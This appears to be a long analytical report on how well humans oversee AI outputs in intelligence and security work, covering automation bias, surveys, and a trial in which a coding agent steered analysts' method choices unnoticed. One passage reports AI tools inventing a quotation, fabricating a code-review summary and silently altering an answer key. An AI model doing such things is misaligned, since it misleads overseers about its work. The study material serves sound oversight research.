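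These cases are relevant to oversight because the guidance had already misled the team. Respondents might not have counted a bad answer that a reviewer spotted and deleted at once, so many of the 4.75 cases were probably errors that the first person to see them missed and somebody caught later. SANS did not publish how much later, which could matter a great deal.

The figure is not an error rate, because we don't know how often the teams used AI. A team misled 21 times in 20,000 alerts would have a far better record than one misled twice in ten. A careful team may also report a higher count because it investigates its mistakes. The 32% who answered "never" may have had good tools, used them little or failed to notice errors, and the other bands also leave out errors that nobody noticed.

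People need to know a subject to recognise errors in it, and intelligence officials fear that automation will erode that knowledge. One respondent to the SANS survey raised a similar concern. The respondent described treating AI as "a digital intern" and checking its work, but warned that staff who stopped practising would lack the skills to step in when it failed.

Reviewers cannot catch some errors at the time of review. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, distinguishes AI that describes the current situation from AI that predicts events or assesses an enemy's intent. It points out that nobody can know in advance whether a prediction or an assessment of intent is true, and people may still dispute it afterwards. An analyst can use a satellite image to check a claim that a brigade has moved, but for a claim that its commander plans to attack, the analyst can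 check only whether the evidence and reasoning support it. AI-drafted key judgements would often be predictions or assessments of intent, so a reviewer's approval should not be taken as confirmation that they are right.

### Checking the tool as well as the output

Organisations can make up for some of these limits by testing the tool itself. In Bromiley's survey, 52% of practitioners periodically reviewed their AI, 49% examined incidents afterwards, 41% ran AI alongside a traditional system and 29% compared it with industry benchmarks. Examining an incident starts from a problem the team already knows about, while running two systems side by side can reveal a threat that the AI missed and the older system caught.

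Recall is the share of real threats that a model finds, so missed threats lower it. The model in the election example found 90 of 300 fake accounts, a recall of 30%. Only 25% of practitioners tracked recall. The most common measure of success, at 45%, was time and money saved by reducing manual work. A tool that missed more attacks could even score better on that measure because there would be fewer alerts to investigate.

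Recall is hard to measure because someone has to find the attacks that the tool missed. An intelligence agency testing its ranking software would likewise have to find the important reports that the software ranked low.

### The power to overrule in practice

Directive 505 gives American intelligence staff the power to reject AI findings, but rejecting a finding may be harder than approving it. Approving a summary can take one click. An analyst who rejects it may have to write a replacement, explain the delay and defend the decision if the summary turns out to be right. This extra burden could lead an analyst with real doubts to approve the summary anyway.

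Under Directive 203, analysts can formally complain about bias or a lack of objectivity. They normally start with their own agency's procedures and can then go to an independent ombuds at ODNI, who handles complaints confidentially. This could help an analyst whose manager keeps insisting on a flawed AI judgement, but it is much too slow for a summary due the same day.

People responsible for the rules can also lack power. Bromiley quotes a respondent who said the job was to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore". The complaint was about how an organisation governs AI rather than about a particular output, but a reviewer is in much the same position if a manager can send out a summary the reviewer has rejected.

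An agency could partly test whether human review is working by counting how often reviewers reject or correct AI outputs. Suppose tests show that 2% of a tool's summaries contain a serious error. Reviewers should then find about 20 in every 1,000 summaries. If they changed none, the agency would have good reason to think that the reviews were failing, whether from lack of time, knowledge or authority. Even if they rejected 20, the agency would need to check that those were the summaries with serious errors. No intelligence agency appears to have published such a count.

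## What happens when an AI output is convincing and wrong

In real intelligence work, it may take years to learn which AI outputs were wrong. In an experiment, the researchers know the right answers in advance, so they can compare what people did with what they should have done.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 AI outputs, each naming the military unit in a satellite photograph. Ninety are correct. The analyst accepts those and six of the ten wrong ones, and corrects the other four.

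| | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct use: 90 | Algorithm aversion: 0 |
| AI is wrong | Automation bias: 6 | Correct rejection: 4 |

The final result is 94% correct. The AI alone would have scored 90%, so the review helped, but it missed six of the AI's ten errors. A manager who saw only the 94% would not know that. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) makes a similar point, that people's behavior during a task can show over-reliance even when the result does not.

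A more suspicious analyst could do worse overall. One who catches eight of the ten errors but also replaces nine of the right outputs with wrong answers would end up with 89% accuracy, slightly worse than with no review. The agency might still prefer this analyst if the errors that no one else caught concerned units preparing an attack.

An analyst can accept an AI's error without showing automation bias. If a photograph is too blurred to tell which unit it shows, an analyst who accepts the AI's wrong identification may have been unlucky. To measure the bias, an experiment has to give people evidence against the AI's answer and see whether they still accept that answer.

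### Why fluent errors might survive review

Fluent errors may be especially likely to get through, according to this argument:

1. Reviewers spend scarce time where something looks wrong.
2. Fluent output rarely looks wrong.
3. So the errors in fluent output get the least checking.

The CIA's journal published part of this argument in June 2026, warning that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that busy analysts may accept them uncritically. In the border example, the analyst would go back to the reports if the summary were garbled, but would have no such reason to if it were clear and left out the ammunition and the blood supplies.

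If the argument is right, telling reviewers to look harder at anything suspicious would not help much. But the argument covers only how much checking an error gets, and reviewers can also miss errors in a text they have read closely. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials in which scientists reviewed papers containing major errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten errors, and 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors. So more time alone might not make an analyst's review reliable.

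### Where analysts spend their checking time

Older research gives some support to the idea that reviewers look where something seems wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed over-reliance to how people divide limited attention. Ellison (2026) argues in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* that analysts scrutinise outputs less when the outputs match what they already expected. The essay offers no data on this, but if it is right, an analyst who expects an annual exercise is most likely to miss an error in a summary that confirms that expectation.

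In the crime-linkage study by Woodhams and colleagues, six analysts from a specialist unit of Britain's National Crime Agency, three of them senior, tried a tool that compares sexual offences by strangers. For each offence, the tool ranks others by the probability that the same person committed them. The analysts worked on real cases over 16 sessions while an eye-tracker followed their gaze, software logged their clicks and two researchers took notes.

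The analysts could also open a table showing which behaviours two offences had in common. The table did not depend on the AI's predictions and resembled those they normally built by hand. They opened it 279 times, and at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions, usually to compare one offence with the original. On the main screen, they looked most often at the case reference numbers, which they used to find more information in other databases.

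The AI's ranking influenced where the analysts looked. They stopped reading the probability scores partway down the list, although they still looked at how close some of the lower-ranked offences were in location and method. This does not fit the argument neatly, because they seem to have concentrated on the AI's strongest suggestions, not on those that looked wrong. That is a sensible way to check for false links but could miss a real link that the AI ranked low. The study could not test for this because the analysts saw only the top 20 offences, which by design included at least one real link.

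The amount of checking also varied. One analyst had the table open for 47 minutes in the first session, 19 seconds in the second and 11 seconds in the third. The first case was more complex, and the analyst may have done more checking in other databases, which the eye-tracker did not record. Time with the table open is a rough measure of attention. Another analyst had it open for a total of almost 129 minutes in one session, longer than a typical session, so it was probably sometimes open while the analyst looked at something else.

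One chart in the tool accidentally displayed incorrect data, and participants told the researchers. Woodhams and colleagues do not report how many people noticed, how quickly, or how obvious the error was. Still, the analysts who reported it were paying enough attention to question something the tool showed them.

The study is good evidence that analysts can use AI suggestions alongside their traditional methods. It cannot show how often they accept wrong suggestions, because it does not report whether their decisions were correct. The six analysts were volunteers working under close observation, so they may have checked more than they normally would.

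### Do wrong outputs look wrong?

Writing quality no longer helps much in telling AI text from human text. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that both experts and non-experts struggle to identify AI-generated academic writing and often rate it as similar in quality to human writing. But readers who can't tell whether AI wrote a sentence may still see that it is false. For example, an analyst who knows that a general retired last year will question a fluent summary that says the general is still in command.

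*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* argues that fluent writing in itself makes people less sceptical. It cites an experiment with 900 participants in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political topics. The experiment is weak evidence that fluency leads people to accept errors, because GPT-4 had personal information about the participants, which may have made it more persuasive. Changing someone's mind about politics is also different from getting them to believe a factual mistake.

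In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali and colleagues tested how well 32 US government analysts could tell real photographs of people from AI-generated ones. Each analyst judged 40 images, took a 30-minute training session and then judged another 40. Half the analysts saw one set of images first and half saw the other, so the researchers could compare accuracy on the same images with and without training.

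Before the training, the analysts were right about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Members of the public had scored about 75% in an earlier study that used a larger set including these images, so experience as an intelligence analyst gave no obvious advantage.

Analysts spotted most of the fakes. Before training, one of the two groups correctly identified 78% of the AI-generated images but only 67% of the real photographs, and the other group did slightly worse on both. Analysts were therefore more likely to call a real photograph fake than to accept a fake as real. They still missed about a fifth of the fakes, even though they had as much time as they wanted and had been told that half the images were fake, which they would not be told in ordinary work.

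The images came from 2024 software, and newer generators probably leave fewer visible flaws. An AI-generated image can contain an obvious error, such as a sixth finger or a chair floating above the floor, but a summary that leaves out four reports may contain nothing odd. Analysts may therefore be worse at catching errors in text than they were with these images. The study also didn't test whether analysts accept AI advice, because no system recommended an answer.

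### Switching answers after AI advice

Two experiments on a military task gave people AI advice that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each.

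After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether that adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether the advice was correct.

People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%. The chance was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right.

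Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as a sign that people with a little knowledge rely on AI too much. But switching is the right choice when the first answer was wrong and the advice is right, so the switching rate alone can't show who relied too much. Better evidence is that, among participants who did badly in practice, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately, with accuracy rising from around 50% to nearly 70%. The results at the top of the scale may rest on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

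Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated right advice from wrong and sorted the results into the four cases of reliance. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Accepting wrong advice in those rounds meets the strict definition of automation bias.

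Across all the trials counted, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, but their average score for trust in AI was slightly higher (0.61 against 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1), so a survey of trust alone would not have shown the difference.

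The figures for rejecting correct advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that both groups were more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. They say they selected trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions, would produce about 524 trials before that selection, and the paper counts 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the paper counts 1,592.

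The totals therefore seem to include trials in which the AI and the participant gave the same answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected good advice. The true rejection rate could be much lower than 44%.

The comparison on wrong advice is more reliable. The cadets scored 77% in practice and the public 52%, so wrong advice probably contradicted a right answer more often for the cadets, giving them more chances to be misled. They were still misled less often, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

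West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about making decisions in war, which may explain the result. But the two surveys were three years apart, chatbots became common in between, and the public sample came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to intelligence analysts. The AI's advice was wrong about half the time, so participants lost little by ignoring it. An agency would be unlikely to adopt such a poor tool, and a better one might be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The aircraft task also had a checkable answer on the screen, which many intelligence questions lack.

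### Do experts do better on their own tasks?

Many experiments on automation bias use online workers who earn more by finishing quickly and lose nothing if the answer is wrong. An analyst who has to defend an assessment to a president has a much stronger reason to check. These experiments may therefore overstate automation bias among analysts.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found some support for this objection. It reviewed studies of AI systems that give reasons for their recommendations. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, and two used experts on tasks unlike their real work. The review describes three more that tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also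 used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs.

The numbers need some caution because five, two and three add up to ten, not nine. They also don't reflect the size of each study. Experts are hard to recruit, and Kamali and colleagues list comparable experiments with 29 journalists, 48 factory workers and 20 designers. Studies this small could easily miss a modest bias, so finding none is weaker evidence than it seems.

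Some intelligence questions also resemble the tasks where people rely on AI most. Ziadeh and Knoche report that most studies that found automation bias involved predictions made without important information, which are closer to the mysteries of intelligence work than to its puzzles.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In one experiment it describes, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Being accountable for an assessment could make an analyst more likely to correct such mistakes, but a close deadline could have the opposite effect.

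Experts may also become worse at a task after they start using AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% within three months of its introduction. Experts who are good at catching an AI's errors in a one-day experiment might get worse at it later, and the experiment would not show this.

Experts who are less prone to automation bias may still use AI poorly. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own. The doctors may have rejected good advice or not known how to ask for it.

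Error rates from online workers are not a reliable guide to how often analysts accept wrong outputs. But professionals may also accept convincing errors. About two-thirds of the security professionals SANS surveyed said AI guidance had misled their team in the past year.

### What training gains and what it costs

The half-hour training raised intelligence analysts' accuracy in judging images by about nine percentage points, to roughly 82%, though the true gain could plausibly be between about three and 15 points. The expert showed the analysts 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, and pointed out flaws in anatomy, lighting, objects and style. The analysts' comments then became more specific, from "something looks off" to "chair seats don't levitate, usually".

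Most of the gain came from real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14 points. Accuracy on AI-generated images rose by four points, which could easily be chance. The training therefore made analysts less likely to reject real photographs, but there is no clear evidence that it helped them catch convincing fakes.

This could still save an agency a lot of work. Suppose analysts receive 1,000 images, 20 of them fake, and perform as they did in the experiment. They would wrongly flag about 323 of the 980 real photographs before training and about 184 after it, leaving staff roughly 139 fewer false alarms to investigate. But they would miss about four of the 20 fakes either way, so almost as many fakes would reach an assessment.

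Other courses have produced the opposite pattern. Kamali and colleagues describe training on AI-generated faces that improved detection of fakes by nearly 20 points but made people five points worse on real faces. An agency choosing a course would need to know which error matters more in its work and how the course affects each one, which a single accuracy score would not show.

The training took only half an hour of each analyst's time, plus the expert's time. Kamali and colleagues did not test the analysts again days or weeks later, so the benefit may have faded. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics seemed to gain the most, but each experience group had only about ten people.

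There is less evidence on training people to find errors in text. In the trial with 522 scientific reviewers, short training packages produced only modest improvements. Ellison proposes a broader course that would teach all-source analysts to ask what questions a tool can answer, what data its developers trained it on, and what its outputs represent. This might help analysts decide which outputs to check most carefully, but Ellison does not test it.

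### What extra checking gains and what it costs

One promising method is to have people reach their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that found this reduces over-reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche report that it can also make decisions more accurate. For the border assessment, an analyst could read a sample of the reports and write down a provisional answer before opening the AI summary. The drawback is that the analyst has to do some of the work the tool was supposed to save.

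Asking the AI to explain itself takes less time, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance. It also reports that they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact paragraph behind a claim should therefore help more than a page of plausible reasoning, which the analyst would also have to check.

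In another trial described in *AI Consilium*, doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. The extra time could be worthwhile for an important intelligence assessment but too much for a summary due in ten minutes.

Researchers have also caught fluent errors by checking AI output line by line. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of confident mistakes by language models, used AI tools in its own analysis. The tools invented a quotation, fabricated a summary of a code review and silently altered an answer key. People found each error before publication. But the researchers were studying this kind of error, so they had more reason than most to look for it, and nobody knows how many errors they missed.

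Agencies could test how well their own reviewers catch errors by running "reliance drills", which Bengio and colleagues mention as a way to monitor over-reliance. A manager could slip ten summaries with known errors into a week's work and count how many the analysts reject. Including sound summaries would show how often they reject good ones. The drills would take analysts' time, and the agency would have to ensure no planted error reached a policymaker.

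Another option is to use AI to check AI output. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so these results don't show how well the systems distinguish errors from correct text, or how much work it would take to sort through everything they flag.

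Adding more AI reviewers may also help less than one would expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes.

Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. The flaw in the border summary is also an omission, so an AI checker given only the summary would probably miss it too. The checker would be more likely to catch it if the agency also provided the 200 original reports and asked which ones did not fit the conclusion.

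## What analysts' own reports can and cannot reveal

Most of the public evidence on AI in intelligence work comes from asking people about their own work or their organisation's. Their answers can reveal a failure of oversight only if they have noticed it. An agency that asks its analysts whether they catch errors like the missing reports in the border summary will therefore not learn about the errors they missed.

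### Why a reassuring answer may be wrong

The main reason for doubt is a short argument:

1. Respondents can report only what they notice.
2. AI can influence people without their noticing.
3. So respondents may say that humans make the judgements even where AI has taken them over.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The conclusion is only that a survey can mislead in this way, not that any particular survey has. How much this matters depends on the second premise and on whether unnoticed influence affects experts as well as novices.

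Analysts can report only the outright errors they catch. Suppose two analysts each read 100 outputs in a month, ten of them wrong, and one catches eight errors while the other catches three. The first would put the tool's error rate at 8% and the second at 3%, when it is really 10%. The second analyst's report makes the tool look better, even though that analyst missed seven errors and the first missed only two.

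Comparisons over time can mislead in the same way. If a training course taught the less careful analyst to catch six errors, the number reported would double. A manager might conclude that the tool had got worse, even though the analyst was now missing four errors instead of seven.

### An experiment with randomly chosen advice

The best evidence for the second premise comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. They specialised in causal inference (working out from data whether one thing caused another), not intelligence analysis. The researchers came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its fellowship programme.

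Each participant used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or discontinue it. They had to make four choices of method. The options in the table come from Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), and the percentages come from *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, a Ukrainian news report by OBOZ.UA.

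| Choice | The two options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per dollar of operating costs | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or equally | 90% |
| How to compare the farms | By their adjusted yields, or by how much yields changed over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members of the cooperative, or only those in the programme | 81% |

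These choices can affect the answer. For example, the programme may look good on yield per hectare but poor on yield per dollar if it persuades farmers to buy a lot of fertiliser. But both options were defensible in every case, so neither was an error.

For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the researchers did not tell participants this. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian press report, the agents had to argue for their option without distorting the data and change position if the evidence contradicted it. Because the coin decided what the agent favoured, participants could not have agreed with it so often just because both had recognised the better option.

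On average, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. That figure overstates the agent's influence, because someone who ignored the agent would still match it half the time. Participants chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it didn't, which is a better measure. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the choices would have changed had the coin landed the other way. The other 28% would have stayed the same, and half of those matched the agent by luck, which accounts for the rest of the 86%.

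The agent also changed the minds of participants who had already stated a preference. Mediafax reports that they switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

The agent's advice on the final recommendation had less effect. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of participants recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it did not. After adjusting for differences between participants, Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated the effect of this advice at 17 percentage points, which could plausibly be chance (p = 0.069). By that stage, according to OBOZ.UA, participants had their own results and could compare them with a set threshold of a 3–4% productivity gain.

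However, the agent's earlier advice had helped to produce those results. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue from the options the agent had favoured in the four choices of method, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. A participant could therefore ignore the agent's final advice and still make the recommendation that its earlier advice had led to.

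In the farm experiment, decisions about how to do the analysis did much to determine what it recommended. This is a problem for any rule that leaves the method to AI and the conclusion to humans. Anthropic found roughly that division of labour in a separate study of how people use Claude Code, with people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how.

### What the participants said afterwards

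Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. These percentages fit a group of 48 people (25, 37 and 7), so two of the 50 participants probably did not answer.

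The most worrying result for surveys is that the agent influenced participants who called the recommendation their own about as much as those who gave the agent more of the credit, OBOZ.UA reports. Participants who followed the agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as the others, according to Mediafax. A researcher could not have used participants' sense of ownership or confidence to identify who had deferred most. Turner also concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

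Participants in the experiment left the agent's influence out of their accounts, but they may have been aware of it. Someone who is asked why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give the reason without saying who suggested it. Herdagdelen and colleagues do not establish whether participants were persuaded or just went along. A survey could miss the influence in either case, though a more direct question might reveal it among people who knew they were going along.

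Many participants would also pass part of the earlier test for owning a conclusion, because the agent had given them honest arguments and they could defend their choice with reasons drawn from the evidence. But many of them would probably have defended the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way.

An experiment with estate agents gives more direct evidence that experts don't notice, or don't admit, what has influenced them. Researchers gave them property listings with manipulated prices, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. The estate agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience, but the false prices swayed them as much as they swayed undergraduates. The undergraduates admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

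Confidence can also rise when AI makes people less accurate. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article, describes five experiments that Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome and two colleagues ran with 3,132 participants. The questions were hard, and participants could always answer "I don't know". They did so far less often when the researchers gave them deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

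People may also fail to notice that they got a worse result because they never see the better one. In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents made deals on people's behalf, and participants with a weaker model got worse prices. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for those with the stronger model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Analysts are in a similar position because they see the summary their tool wrote but not the one a better tool would have written.

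### Is following reasonable advice a failure?

TecnoAndroid objects that people can follow a convincing and methodologically sound argument without giving up their independence. Analysts often take advice on methods from colleagues, and no one in the farm experiment made a mistake just by choosing the option the agent favoured.

Participants may even have worked better with the agent. Mediafax reports that they took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 minutes for 11 other analysts who had chosen to work without AI. Three of the 50 participants made serious errors of method, as did six of the 11 others. But those who worked without AI had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain these differences.

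The experiment also covered only one task, and the researchers had set up the agents to favour an option, as UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes. An ordinary agent might present both options more evenly or not strongly favour either, so the 86% is a poor estimate of how often analysts defer to AI in everyday work.

The objection is right about individual analysts but weaker for the profession as a whole. Suppose five agencies each ask an analyst to choose between two defensible readings of the same evidence. If the analysts work independently and each reading is equally likely, all five will agree about 6% of the time. If they all use a model that suggests the same reading to each of them, and each has an 86% chance of following it, all five will agree about 47% of the time. A president could mistake that agreement for five separate confirmations.

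Deferring to the agent may have been sensible, but participants' answers about whose recommendation it was still gave little indication of how much they had deferred.

### What respondents can see for themselves

Surveys work much better for things people can observe directly, such as which tools they have and whether they use them. For example, Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Anthropic sells both kinds of tool, and the sample may not represent all social scientists, but few respondents would be wrong about whether they had used one.

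People can also report what they think the rules are and which failures they have noticed. In the SANS surveys, many security staff said they knew of no formal AI policy, and many said they had caught AI guidance misleading their team.

Surveys could detect some failures of oversight. Analysts can report on four of the five conditions for a meaningful review, such as whether they had enough time. They are badly placed to judge the fifth, whether they can recognise an error, because they do not know about the errors they missed.

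Unwelcome answers deserve more weight than reassuring ones. If 60% of an agency's analysts told their employer they had no time to open the sources, the agency would have good reason to believe them, since they would have little to gain by saying so. The agency would learn much less if 95% said they always exercised their own judgement.

People are less reliable when they estimate amounts. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much one of the company's models had increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower and cites research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showing that developers tend to overestimate such gains. Intelligence teams' estimates of the time AI saves them may well be too high too.

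### Small samples and volunteers

The usual margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. It is about ±5 percentage points for the finding that 45% of 401 respondents' organisations used AI in threat intelligence, and about ±14 points for an answer given by 50% of 51 people. The 2025 SANS survey of threat intelligence had 53 government respondents, so a result for them alone could have a margin of error nearly that large.

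Both calculations assume a random sample, in which everyone in the group being studied had a known chance of selection. They measure how far the result might be off because of who happened to be picked. These surveys rely on people who chose to respond, which can cause error that the calculations do not measure.

The error from who chooses to respond can be far larger than the margin of sampling error. Suppose teams that use AI are twice as likely as others to answer a survey about their work. If 29% of all teams use AI, about 45% of those that respond will be users. The result would be 16 points too high, and collecting 4,000 answers instead of 401 would not correct it.

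Researchers often have to accept whoever volunteers. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) say that heavy workloads, burnout and confidentiality make it hard to survey staff at security operations centres. They recruited only six people for their own questionnaire on AI in these centres. They also cite research showing that online surveys in general average a response rate of about 44%, 11 or 12 percentage points lower than for other methods.

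Giarimpampa and colleagues tested whether six language models could answer questions in experts' place. The simulated experts gave consistent answers, but these differed from real experts' answers, varying too little and clustering around the middle of the scale. The researchers conclude that language models can help to test a questionnaire but can't replace the people it is for. The models they used are now old, and newer ones might imitate experts better, but a model's answers can't show whether a particular analyst opened the sources on a given day.

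### Sponsors, wording and secrecy

Companies that sell AI tools pay for many of these surveys. A sponsor can influence the results without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, inviting its own customers or publicising only some of the answers. In May 2026 the software company Alteryx surveyed data analysts, who mostly study business data and are not intelligence analysts. Alteryx's *65% of Analysts Say AI Works Best When the Logic is Managed* (2026) reports that 46% favoured a human in the loop and 3% preferred fully autonomous AI. The company presents this as evidence that AI needs human oversight and "governed workflows", while describing its product as AI-ready.

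The wording of that question is a bigger problem than the sponsor. It asked what analysts preferred, and someone can prefer human review while approving AI outputs without reading them. Another question came closer to measuring practice, with analysts reporting that they spent an average of 3.7 hours a week checking and correcting AI outputs. That figure is still an estimate, but it would be easier to compare with records of their work.

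Individuals also often answer on behalf of their organisation. A respondent at a large bank may not know what its other offices do, and a survey of organisations may count the same one twice if two people from it respond.

Secrecy makes these problems harder to correct in studies of government analysts. Outside researchers have no list of these analysts to sample from, and the analysts may not be free to describe their tools. The officials, former staff and few analysts who speak publicly may differ a great deal from an analyst working to a tight deadline.

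Official rules can also affect the answers. American intelligence staff are responsible for any analysis they derive from AI, so an analyst who told their employer that they often approve summaries without reading them would be admitting to poor work. Anonymity helps, but analysts may doubt that a survey is anonymous if their employer runs it on its own network.

A list experiment can reduce that pressure. Researchers give half the analysts four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work". The other half get the same four plus "I have approved an AI summary without reading it". Everyone says only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% have approved a summary unread, and no analyst has had to admit it individually. However, the method needs many people. With 100 in each half, and answers that typically differ from the average by about one, the margin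 of error would be around ±28 points.

### A survey that could find missed errors

An agency can do better than outside researchers because it knows who its analysts are. It can draw a real random sample or ask everyone. A better survey would start with the last assessment each analyst finished instead of asking what they usually do. The agency could ask:

- Did AI translate, rank, summarise or draft any of the material?
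- Which of the original reports did you open?
- What did you think the answer was before you saw the AI's version?
- What did you change or reject?

In the farm experiment, participants remembered most of their decisions but often left the agent out when explaining them. That is a reason to ask analysts what they did and to put less weight on their explanations of why they did it.

The agency could then compare the answers with logs from the AI tools. If 80% of analysts said they opened the original reports and the logs showed that 50% had, the agency would have reason to be cautious about their other answers too. The logs would miss any reports that analysts read on paper, and they would not show whether analysts read the reports they opened.

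Besides requiring engineering work, logging could change how analysts use the tool. Those who don't want their managers to time them might avoid it, and others might click on sources just to look careful. The agency could limit this by giving the logs to a separate research team that removes names before reporting the results. It would also have to protect the logs, because a record of what its analysts read would be valuable to a foreign spy.

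The agency could find the errors that analysts miss by running reliance drills in a training course, which would keep the planted errors out of real assessments. Analysts could work through an old case with ten known errors in the AI outputs, and the agency could compare how many each analyst caught. Analysts would probably catch more than they do at their desks, because people on a course expect to be tested.

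Planted errors would not reveal the kind of influence Anthropic found, where neither option was wrong. To detect it, the agency could include evidence that supports two explanations equally well, such as an exercise and a bluff. Half the analysts would get an AI draft that favours the exercise, and the other half would get one that favours the bluff. The difference between the two groups' conclusions would measure the AI's influence, whether or not anyone noticed it. Each analyst should face several such choices, because one choice each from 50 people would reveal only a large effect.

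Repeating the survey and the training test every year would show whether oversight was improving as models and habits changed. The agency would need to keep the survey's main questions the same but write new test cases of similar difficulty, since analysts would tell each other about the old ones.

For an agency with 200 analysts, the working time might look like this:

| Part | Assumption | Hours in the first year | Hours in later years |
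|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the last assessment | 200 analysts, 15 minutes each | 50 | 50 |
| Comparison with logs | One engineer for a month, then a week a year | 160 | 40 |
| Writing the training cases | Two experts for two weeks | 160 | 160 |
| Running the training | 50 analysts, four hours each | 200 | 200 |
| Total | | 570 | 450 |

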